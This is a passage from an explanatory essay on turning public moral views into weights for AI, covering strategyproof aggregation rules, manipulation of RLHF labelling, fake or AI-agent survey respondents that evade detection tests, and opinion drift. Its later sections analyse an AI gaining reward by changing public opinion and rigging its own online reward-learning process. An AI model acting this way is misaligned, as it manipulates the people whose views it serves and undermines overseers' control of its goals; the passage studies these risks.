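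- If Quinn exaggerated and reported only C, the weights would have to be 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Honesty serves her at least as well only if C's weight after honest reports is at least 1/3.

No weight for C meets both conditions. Designers who want weights to follow the distribution of views can hardly give up proportionality, so they must accept some results that everyone would agree to change.

The newest paper, *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), measures how much total satisfaction can be lost by requiring a rule to be proportional. A person's satisfaction is the overlap between the weights she wants and the weights she gets. With *m* theories, every proportional rule has a worst case in which the highest possible total satisfaction is at least (√*m* + 1)/2 times what the rule delivers. This factor is about 1.37 for three theories and 2 for nine.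 The paper's new moving phantom rule, UtilProp, is proportional and never does worse than this. It always gives at least as much total satisfaction as any other proportional moving phantom rule, including independent markets, so on this measure it is the best known rule that is both strategyproof and proportional.

Proportionality is also a weak guarantee, because it applies only when each person puts all their weight on one theory. For mixed opinions, Caragiannis and colleagues measure how far a rule's result can be from the average of the honest reports, adding up the differences across theories. With three theories, the distance can reach at least 0.686 under independent markets. Under a rule they designed, it stays within about 0.667, which is virtually the best that any moving phantom rule can do. At that distance, a third of the weight is on different theories than in the average. With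 very many theories, the distance under both rules can come close to the maximum of 2, where the result and the average put weight on entirely different theories.

Strategyproof rules other than moving phantoms don't help. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found such rules, but also proved that any continuous strategyproof rule that treats all people and all theories alike can be at least (*m* − 1)/*m* away from the average, or 0.667 for three theories. Cembrano and colleagues considered a stronger kind of fairness, in which each of *n* people controls 1/*n* of the total weight and can assign it only to theories that don't already have more than she wants. No strategyproof rule that treats all theories alike can guarantee this.

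These are worst cases, and the results for typical surveys may be much closer to the average. But anyone who defends distribution-tracking weights because they reflect what people believe has to accept that a rule that gets people to report honestly can produce weights far from what they report.

### Leaving the choice to chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to lotteries. The lottery described earlier, in which each theory's chance equals its share of the reports, is known as random dictatorship because it amounts to drawing one person's report and acting on it alone. People also gain nothing by misreporting if they report full sets of weights, and the average over many draws then equals the average of their true weights, which no strategyproof rule without chance can match.

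In the moral parliament, Newberry and Ord let the delegates bargain before such a lottery, and they call this proportional chances voting. A 51% majority has a 51% chance of getting its way rather than complete control. Even a small group's votes carry some probability, so the other delegates have a reason to offer it a compromise in return for those votes. Newberry and Ord reject the label "random dictator" because the winning vote may be for a compromise that suits most delegates.

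With real people, misreporting wouldn't help a group in the final vote, but it could help in the bargaining. A group could pretend to find a reasonable compromise intolerable in order to get a better one.

Newberry and Ord recognise that a lottery might select an option that almost everyone rejects. They propose letting the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, then picking the option with the most votes. They admit that delegates in a real parliament would realise this, at least over time. An AI developer who used this method with the public would have to deceive millions of people indefinitely, and once people found out, they would again have the usual reasons to vote tactically.

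A genuine lottery is hard to defend for grave decisions. Suppose 1% of people hold a view that calls for some irreversible harm. If the AI draws a new report at random for each of 100 decisions where that harm is possible, the 1% have a 63% chance of deciding at least one. If it draws once and keeps the result, they have a 1% chance of deciding all 100. A lottery suits small, reversible decisions better, because the draws even out over many of them. The designers could exclude options that nearly everyone rejects, but then people would have a reason to misreport what they reject.

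### Overstated stakes

A better way of counting supporters does not stop them from overstating their theory's scores. The usual remedy is to put all theories on the same scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available act as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This resembles an election in which each voter scores the candidates from 0 to 10.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into only two categories. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If each theory's worst act counts the same, lying is as bad under the absolute rule as causing 10 billion lives of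 agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie must then tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolute rule is only 0.000001%.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance voting, which subtracts each theory's average score and then, as in Bogosian's proposal, divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The absolute rule puts nearly all acts at one of two extremes, so its scores are widely spread and the division shrinks them a great deal. They argue that this gives each theory "equal say", so its influence depends only on its weight. They see no need to worry about theories "lying" about their scores, but they are discussing one person's uncertainty, not a survey of supporters.

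Dividing each theory's scores by their spread cancels any exaggeration that multiplies all of a group's scores by the same number, but the group can still move its claimed stakes from one issue to another. Suppose the AI faces two issues, each with two possible acts, and gives theory A a weight of 0.6 and theory B a weight of 0.4. A theory's stake in an issue is the difference between its scores for the two acts. In this simple case, equal spread means that the squares of a theory's two stakes must sum to a fixed total, say 100.

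| | Stake on issue 1 | Stake on issue 2 | Weighted stake on issue 1 | Weighted stake on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| B, honest | 6 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| B, shifted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

If both groups are honest, A wins both issues. B's supporters would lose the first issue anyway, so they claim not to care about it and win the second by 4.0 to 3.6. A's supporters can protect themselves by claiming about 7.1 on both issues, which gives them 4.2 on each. Both groups are then misreporting their stakes.

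The AI could prevent the shift by applying the division separately to each issue. But it would then treat a trivial issue and a serious one as equally important to every theory, and with only two acts it would just be counting supporters. More refined scoring systems cannot remove the gain from misreporting altogether, because a score is just a more detailed ballot. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies whenever the AI must choose one of three or more acts without a lottery and people may rank those acts in any order.

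### Where the guarantees fail

Strategyproof rules for weights assume that people care about the weights themselves. Most people probably care more about what the AI does. Suppose the AI will build no dam if A's weight is below 0.35, a small dam if it is between 0.35 and 0.45, and a large dam if it is above 0.45. Hugo would most like no dam, but he prefers the large dam to the small one because he thinks the small one would flood the valley without producing much power. With evenly spaced phantoms, honest reports give a weight of 0.40 and a small dam. If Hugo reports 0.5 instead of 0.3, the weight rises to 0.5 and he gets the large dam. His preferences about the weight are not single-peaked, so Moulin's result doesn't guarantee that he does best by reporting honestly.

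This problem should be smaller when the same weights govern thousands of decisions that nobody can foresee. People then have little basis for judging the weights except whether those weights are close to the ones they think right.

With three or more theories, the rules also assume that a percentage point counts the same whichever theory it goes to, even though some theories are much more alike than others. Brandt and colleagues mention a similar problem with forecasts. An expert who is certain an earthquake will have magnitude 3 would prefer a group forecast of 6 to one of 9, but the usual measure treats both as equally far from her view.

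Suppose three people each want all the weight to go to a different theory: vertebrate welfare, animal welfare or human welfare. The independent markets rule gives each theory a third. If the supporter of vertebrate welfare claims to want half the weight on her own theory and half on animal welfare, the weights become 0.25 for vertebrate welfare, 0.5 for animal welfare and 0.25 for human welfare. Vertebrate welfare and human welfare each lose 0.08, while animal welfare, which has the same implications for pigs as her own theory, gains 0.17. She gains from misreporting if she doesn't care how much weight human welfare gets and values weight on animal welfare more than half as much as weight on her own theory.

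People might also judge weights by proportion rather than by difference. Someone who wants one theory to have 0.1 and another to have 0.5 may find it much worse for the first to get 0 than for the second to get 0.4. Brandt and colleagues found a rule that is strategyproof, proportional and Pareto optimal for people who care only about the theory that gets the smallest fraction of the weight they want for it. The rule picks the weights that maximise the product of everyone's satisfaction. But such people can manipulate the independent markets rule, so designers need to know how respondents judge weights before choosing a rule, and respondents may not all judge them the same way.

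With two theories, the median rules also prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together. To raise A's weight, someone who didn't want it higher would have to report a higher number, and that person would be worse off. With three theories, groups can gain. The two people who both wanted A to have 0.8 got 0.6 under independent markets. If they agree to report 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they get those weights, and both are better off. This deal harms nobody, but a larger group could make a similar one at other people's expense.

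Under any median rule, an invented respondent counts the same as a real one. If Jon adds one fake person who reports 1, there are six reports and seven evenly spaced phantoms, and A's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This increase of 0.10 is larger than the 0.06 he gained by exaggerating under the mean rule. Preventing it requires checking who is answering, which is separate from choosing a counting rule.

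Honest reports don't protect against persuasion either. If someone convinces Hugo and Ines that A deserves 0.6 rather than 0.3, they report 0.6 truthfully and the weight goes from 0.40 to 0.60. The choice of rule affects only whose change of mind matters. If Lena's support for A rises from 0.8 to 1, the weight rises under the mean rule but stays the same with evenly spaced phantoms, because she was already above the median. A persuader would have to win over people on the other side of the current weight, but a strategyproof rule would then pass on the change in full.

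## How exposed are the present ways of collecting human judgments for AI?

Two methods now in use come close to distribution-tracking weights. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict these choices and score any possible answer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The other method is the public survey, which counts views directly but is seldom used to control an AI.

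RLHF is less similar to a system that sets moral weights from people's views. Its human judges, called labelers, choose between answers rather than theories, so the finished chatbot contains no recorded moral weight of, say, 0.4. Developers usually pool the choices, which leaves the reward model with no information about who made each one. The labelers are also not a fair sample of the public. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that large AI companies employ full-time labelers, and that ChatGPT also sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer. A company can check its employees' work, but not the choices of millions of users judging answers to their own questions. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and discarding the choices of users who don't favour the stronger one often enough. This should catch people who click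 at random, but it would probably miss someone who chooses carefully in general and dishonestly on the few topics she cares about.

### Why pooled comparisons reward misreporting

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. An answer's score depends on how often it would beat another answer, averaged over all the other answers and all labelers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

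Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer X to answer Y, the other 40% prefer Y to X, and everyone ranks Z, an evasive reply, last. The table gives each answer's average share of wins against the other two.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Y's supporters place Z above X | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| X's supporters also place Z above Y | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Y's supporters win by pretending that X is worse than the evasive reply. If X's supporters do the same to Y, X wins again, but the evasive reply, which everybody dislikes, comes second. With one evasive reply, Y's supporters can overturn the result if they make up just over a third of the labelers. With eight, they need only a little over a tenth, because they can mark X as worse than each of them.

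Honest labelers can get a poor result too. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it, giving them a strong motive to exaggerate their preferences.

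Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred from voting theory that labelers have an incentive to misreport, but did not observe them doing so. Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where labelers disagree. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13% of test cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. But developers can't tell from the range whether the disagreement is sincere or feigned. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting systems, still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

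### How much damage one labeler can do

The problem also arises without pooling. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately. In its model, each labeler has a value for every feature an answer can have, such as accuracy or brevity. Her score for an answer is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in the answer. She receives a fixed set of pairs of answers, and the more she prefers one answer in a pair, the more reliably she chooses it. A strategic labeler chooses as if her values were different. The aim is to find the behaviour with the highest average score across all labelers.

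Their simplest example has two labelers and two features. Labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labelers are honest, A has the higher total score, 1 to 0.75. If labeler 1 chooses as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, her apparent score for A falls from 0.5 to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her real score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar false report also succeeds against a method that maximises the score of the worst-off labeler.

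The damage from misreporting can be far larger than the gain. The following example uses illustrative numbers but follows the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Ten labelers value accuracy at 1 per unit. An eleventh cares only about favourable mentions of her cause, which she also values at 1 per unit. The method accepts reported values up to 10.

| | Accuracy | Mentions of the cause | Formal tone | Total if all are honest | Total if the eleventh claims to value formal tone at 10 |
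|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 101 |

Exaggerating her real interest would not be enough, because B has so little of what she cares about that even a value of 10 would add only 1 to the total. She instead claims to care about formal tone, which matters to nobody, so no other labeler's choices count against her claim. She gains 0.1, and the other ten lose 100 between them. This is another case of overstated stakes, and it works because the ten honest labelers use only a tenth of the range the method allows.

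Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any strategyproof method with *k* labelers has a worst case in which it achieves at most about 1/*k* of the best possible total score. The proof turns an election into a labelling problem, with one answer for each candidate. Each labeler scores her favourite at 1, her second choice just below 1 and everything else close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always follow a single labeler or only ever choose between two fixed answers.

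If the method follows labeler 1, it may pick an answer that everyone else ranks last, even when her second choice is everyone else's favourite. It then delivers a total of about 1 when it could have delivered nearly *k*. If it chooses between two fixed answers instead, both may be worthless to everybody. Drawing one labeler at random does no better in the worst case. When each labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the draw always produces an answer that pleases only one person, even though the shared second choice would nearly satisfy them all.

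Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for less hostile conditions. It estimates each labeler's value for each feature, takes each feature's median across labelers, and picks the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values within the margin of error. A labeler may still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on her gain halves whenever the number of comparisons per labeler quadruples.

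The guarantee requires that the features are known, that the scores are simple sums, and that each labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of things the AI might do. Most importantly, the AI must be able to raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. Then the only question about each feature is whether more of it is good or bad, and a labeler who wants more gains nothing by claiming to want less. This last assumption rules out the example with two labelers, in which more of the first feature meant less of the second. It seems unrealistic for moral questions, where the difficulty is usually that more of one good thing means less of another.

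The method also needs the median value to be close to the average. If 60% of labelers value a feature at 1 and 40% value it at −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, so the method would provide more of something that does harm on balance. Adding labelers would not correct this, and a developer who doubles their number would need four times as many comparisons from each one, or eight times as many in total, to keep the same limit on estimation error.

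### Voting on each decision separately

People gain nothing by exaggerating if the AI ignores how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that faces many decisions, each with two options, and looks only at which side each person takes. The AI might follow the majority or choose each side with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Either way, a false vote can only make that decision less likely to go the way the voter wants. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because each vote is between two options and the model assumes that people's satisfaction adds up across decisions.

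The version with probabilities is a random dictatorship that draws a new person for every decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can reproduce its average results to any desired accuracy, so a developer would not need to train a separate model for each person. They also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF has the same overall effect as picking a random labeler each time and copying her choice, provided that the training questions resemble those the AI later faces. In this idealised setting, RLHF is very similar to distribution-tracking weights, except that it tracks labelers' votes on each question instead of their moral theories.

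It is also strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting, if each labeler always gives the same answer to the same question. If labelers instead give more mixed answers when their preferences are weaker, the mixture reveals how strongly each one feels, and a labeler gains by answering more decisively than she really would. Exaggerating further always helps her more. Real people are somewhat inconsistent. In one of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time.

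This result differs from that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which even perfectly consistent labelers have a reason to misreport, because the two papers make different assumptions about how the AI uses the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume it gives the single best answer out of many, so a false win for Z can keep X out of first place. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume it chooses between two options at a time and keeps some randomness. Real chatbots fall between the two, since training favours the highest-scoring answers but usually leaves some variety.

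Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to estimate how much total satisfaction would be lost under the random dictatorship. The data covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and the Moral Machine survey about unavoidable car crashes. The researchers fitted a set of preferences to each person and compared the random dictatorship with the decisions that would give the highest total satisfaction. They expressed the loss as a share of the gap between that highest total and the total that coin tosses would give.

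| Decisions | Average split between the two sides | Satisfaction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Whom a car should spare | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

The loss from the lottery is greatest where people disagree most, which is also where they have the most reason to misreport. In theory the loss can approach the whole benefit, because a small group may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Majority voting on each decision would also be strategyproof, but it would give that small group no influence.

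The figure for car crashes is the least trustworthy, because the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of people's other choices in that survey, compared with 88% for kidneys. The respondents also had no obvious reason to lie, since their answers were not going to control anything, so the tests measure what is lost by guarding against misreporting, not how large the threat is. The three groups' work on RLHF shows what labelers could gain by misreporting, but it includes no case of them doing so to steer a chatbot's values.

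### Too many voices on one side

Even a strategyproof rule needs an accurate count of the people behind the reports. Suppose 1% of the public belongs to a movement, and half its members answer an open online survey about AI ethics. If 1% of everyone else answers, the movement supplies about a third of the responses, even though all the respondents are real people answering honestly. A smaller movement can get the same effect if each member opens several accounts. Wojtowicz and colleagues had to screen out bots before they could use the Moral Machine data, even though that survey did not set the rules for any car.

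AI could make false respondents much more convincing. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and answers as coherently as a person. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless respondents. The paper also cites other work in which a small number of AI-written responses was enough to shift polling estimates.

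Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think this overstates the danger. They distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that remain on a survey panel without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because the better platforms check devices, track each member's behaviour over time and look for groups of accounts that act alike. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can test the agent. Their distinction between the three cases is a good one, though their argument calls for some caution because one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

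The best measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Five tests worked well, using signs such as unnaturally even typing or obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics' panel and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

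These figures can include people as well as AI agents, because someone at home may paste in text or look up an answer and fail a test that she would have passed in a supervised room. The tests can also miss people who write with a chatbot's help, which seems to be common. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on one large platform admitted using AI for open-ended questions, and that the AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. A survey of moral views that relied on written answers could therefore make opinion look more uniform than it is.

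Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the suspect responses cut the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the verified humans' 0.85. This is direct evidence that suspect responses can change a recorded moral opinion, though not that anyone meant to change it. But removing these responses may also remove a real view, because people who use AI to answer surveys may sincerely think it is acceptable.

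One agent was never caught. Its designer knew all five tests and could practise against them, but didn't try to beat one of them because that would have broken the terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, where people took about eight, and cost $6.23 to run for each survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money, but someone who wanted to change an AI's moral weights could have reason to accept the loss. In a survey of 1,000 real people, adding 53 false respondents would make them 5% of the total and cost about $330. If they all reported 1 for a theory with an honest average of 0.4, the average would rise to 0.43. The main obstacles are getting 53 accounts past the platform's checks and finding out which tests the survey uses, which is why Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

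### Keeping each person to one report

A rule for combining responses can resist invented respondents only if it ignores how many people hold each view. Suppose 40 of 100 people back theory A and 60 back theory B. A proportional rule gives A a weight of 0.4. One invented supporter raises that weight to 41/101, or about 0.406, so no proportional rule can remove the gain from inventing people.

One rule removes the gain from inventing reports. If some people want A to have more than 0.5 and others want it to have less, the weight is 0.5. If everyone is on the same side of 0.5, the weight is the report closest to 0.5. Invented reports then either leave the weight unchanged or move it towards 0.5, further from what their inventor wanted. But if 999 people want A to have 0.9 and one person wants 0.1, the weight is still 0.5, so a rule like this no longer tracks the distribution of views.

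Designers who want to keep counting responses must therefore check who is answering. Proof of personhood is any system that gives each human only one credential, for example by checking identity documents, scanning irises or meeting people face to face. Adding a false respondent then costs about as much as getting a real person to cooperate, which may not be much, since people can sell or lend their credentials. Such a system also shuts out people who lack documents or refuse to be scanned, and it gives whoever issues the credentials power over the count. Respondents may worry that someone will link their moral views to their identity, although cryptography can reduce that risk. Proof of personhood also doesn't prevent a movement from skewing the count by getting many of its real members to respond.

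Random sampling gives that movement less influence. If a pollster draws 1,000 names from the whole population, about ten will be members. Suppose nine in ten of them reply and only three in ten of everyone else do. The movement then supplies about 3% of the answers instead of a third. Sampling also keeps out most false respondents, because the pollster chooses whom to contact, so nobody can sign up under an invented identity. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes this point about two long-running surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Both draw fresh samples and interview people face to face, so AI respondents are a negligible concern.

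Random sampling is expensive, and many people refuse to take part. Those who do take part have more influence, so they have more to gain from exaggerating and are more worth bribing. Sampling makes it harder for a group to inflate its numbers, but whether people answer honestly depends on how their answers are counted. RLHF developers could also draw labelers at random from the public, but they would lose the expertise of trained staff and the huge number of free comparisons from users.

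### When the extra voices are real

All of these checks assume the extra respondents are fake. Digital minds, meaning conscious or otherwise morally important minds that run on computers, might one day count as holders of moral views. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have pointed out that equal votes become hard to sustain if some voters can be copied quickly and cheaply. Moral weights that follow the distribution of views have the same problem. A digital mind that doubled its numbers 33 times would have more than 8 billion copies, about as many as there are humans. Proof of personhood would not help, because each copy would genuinely hold the view it reported.

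Human supporters of a theory can also raise its share by having children, but this takes decades and the children may disagree with them. Copies of a mind would start out with the original's opinions. Designers could make all the copies share a single vote, which would remove the gain from copying. That seems fair while the copies are identical, but after years of separate lives they might disagree as much as any group of people do. Sharing one vote would then deny most of them the equal say that distribution-tracking weights are supposed to provide.

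## What happens when the AI can change the opinions that set its weights?

False accounts and copied minds change how many opinions are counted. An AI that talks with millions of people can also change the opinions themselves. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize most approaches to AI alignment for treating human preferences as fixed targets when AI systems help to form them.

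An AI can change public opinion as a side effect of its actions, which is called drift, or because it has an incentive to. The AI gains nothing from drift, but almost any AI that follows opinion and speaks to the public can cause it. An AI has an incentive to change opinion when the change would raise its score, so that planning or training favours actions that bring it about. Whether an AI has this incentive depends on how its designers score it and how far ahead it plans.

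### Drift without intention

Suppose 55% of people hold theory A and 45% hold theory B. Each year 5% of people, drawn at random from both camps, adopt whatever theory the AI argues for, and the AI then resets its weights to the new shares. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. If *s* is A's share and *q* is the fraction of the AI's arguments that favour A, next year's share is

0.95*s* + 0.05*q*

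If the AI argues for each theory in proportion to its weight, *q* equals *s* and the expected share stays where it is. If it always argues for the leading theory, *q* is 1, and A's share after *t* years is

1 − 0.45 × 0.95ᵗ

| What the AI argues for | A's share at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory in proportion to its weight | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| A slightly more often than its weight (60% of the time at first) | 55% | 58% | 63% |
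| Always the leading theory | 55% | 73% | 84% |
| Always B | 55% | 33% | 20% |

(In the second row, the odds that the AI argues for A are the square of A's odds in the population.)

An AI can weight two moral theories in proportion to their human support and still argue for the same theory's answer every time. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness and the stakes are similar under both theories, a weight of 0.55 on theory A is enough for A's preferred answer to win in every conversation.

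Present chatbots tend to give everyone the same answer. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 language models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people which they preferred. Where people split about evenly, a single model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Switching to another company's model rarely changed the advice, because answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. However, the researchers had told the models to commit to one option, and the dilemmas concerned traits such as empathy and assertiveness, not moral theories. Models also don't always side with the majority. Even where people largely agreed, some of the best models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. The last row of the table, where the AI always argues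 for B and B overtakes A within two years, may therefore be as realistic as the third.

Arguing for each theory in proportion to its support keeps the shares steady only if the AI picks a theory anew in each conversation. Suppose it instead picks one theory at random each year, with a 55% chance of picking A in the first year, and argues for that theory all year. A's expected share is still 55%, but after 20 years its actual share will typically be about 11 percentage points higher or lower. In the long run everyone will hold the same theory, with a 45% chance that it is B.

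Opinions can drift even when the AI does not argue for a view. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict the direction of their edits. When asked about atheism, for instance, they responded favourably, but they edited posts against it.

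Small edits can add up, because people respond to the edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. In the paper's mathematical model, each person's opinion is a mixture of her starting opinion and the opinions she reads. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and start at an average of 0.5, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 1, so a post at 0.5 becomes 0.55. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 20% and everyone reads everyone else, the average settles at 0.64, which is nearly three times the shift from a single edit.

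### When the AI learns from the people it has influenced

The drift example assumes that only the AI changes anyone's mind. Suppose that another 5% of people each year form their views without the AI's help and split 55 to 45 in favour of A. If the AI argues for the leading theory, A's share levels off at 77.5% instead of approaching 100%. But if B had led at the start, A's share would have levelled off at 27.5%. The final share would depend on which theory led at the start unless more than half the population formed their views independently each year.

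In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for systems that generate text or images. In each round, users pick their favourites from several outputs, the developers train the next version on those favourites, and users' tastes move towards what the new version typically produces. If the developers use no other data, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users' tastes settle on it. If each round includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system reaches the same final state wherever it started.

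People may also become too confident, because they mistake their own opinion, repeated back by the AI, for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from each user's belief and reports back a combined estimate. Each user treats this estimate as new evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to the others.

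The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the AI's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the AI. If this product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer, no matter how much more evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens if the AI and the users each give the other's reports more than a tenth of their stated credibility. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each report less credibility as the group grows, so the condition does not necessarily hold for millions of users.

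They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four contested political and social questions, using a small language model for both the people and the authority. On all four questions the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion, even though they started out evenly divided on at least one. The evidence from real users is weaker. In about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. But it rose over the whole period among users of the older GPT-3.5, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. The variety of concepts in messages is also only a rough measure of the variety of users' moral views.

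### When the AI gains by changing opinion

Suppose the designers score an AI by how well it satisfies each theory, and they use the weights that apply at the end of the year. Theory A asks only that people keep their promises, and the AI can satisfy it to degree 10. Theory B asks for an end to world poverty, and the AI can satisfy it only to degree 1. If each theory has half the weight, the AI scores

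0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

If it persuades a tenth of the population to move from B to A, it scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

People keep no more promises than before and there is just as much poverty. The score has risen only because fewer people care about poverty.

Rescaling the theories would not remove the incentive. Suppose theory A gives policy X a score of 10 and policy Y a score of 0, while theory B gives X 0 and Y 10. If opinion is evenly split, the AI scores 5 whichever policy it chooses. If 90% of people hold either theory, it can score 9 by choosing the policy that theory favors. The AI therefore gains from getting people to agree, no matter which theory they agree on. Some people might welcome the consensus, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the weights to follow opinion so that no one could impose their values on the rest.

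### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the kinds of influence an AI can have over its own goal. They consider an AI that acts on its goal while still learning it. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores everything the AI does and observes. The learning process gives each possible goal a probability based on what has happened so far. With distribution-tracking weights, the survey and the counting rule serve as the learning process, and the goal is the weighted sum of the theories' scores.

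- A process is riggable if the expected goal depends on how the AI acts.
- It is unriggable if the expected goal is the same whatever the AI does.
- It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI cannot alter.

In the last case, the probability of a goal takes this form:

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The sum runs over all possible worlds. The AI can learn which world it is in by acting, and this affects the second factor, but it cannot change which goal belongs to which world.

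Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the parent's answer determines which career is the right goal. Banking is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1.

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Reveals an answer that was already settled | Uninfluenceable |
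| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Can change the answer, but leaves each career with a 50% chance | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

If the child knows that the parents disagree in this way, asking the mother amounts to choosing to be a banker.

A process can be unsafe even if it is unriggable, meaning that the AI cannot push the expected goal in either direction. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI may swap the goals, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White's victory is the goal with probability one half whether or not the AI swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the AI can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier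 than winning one.

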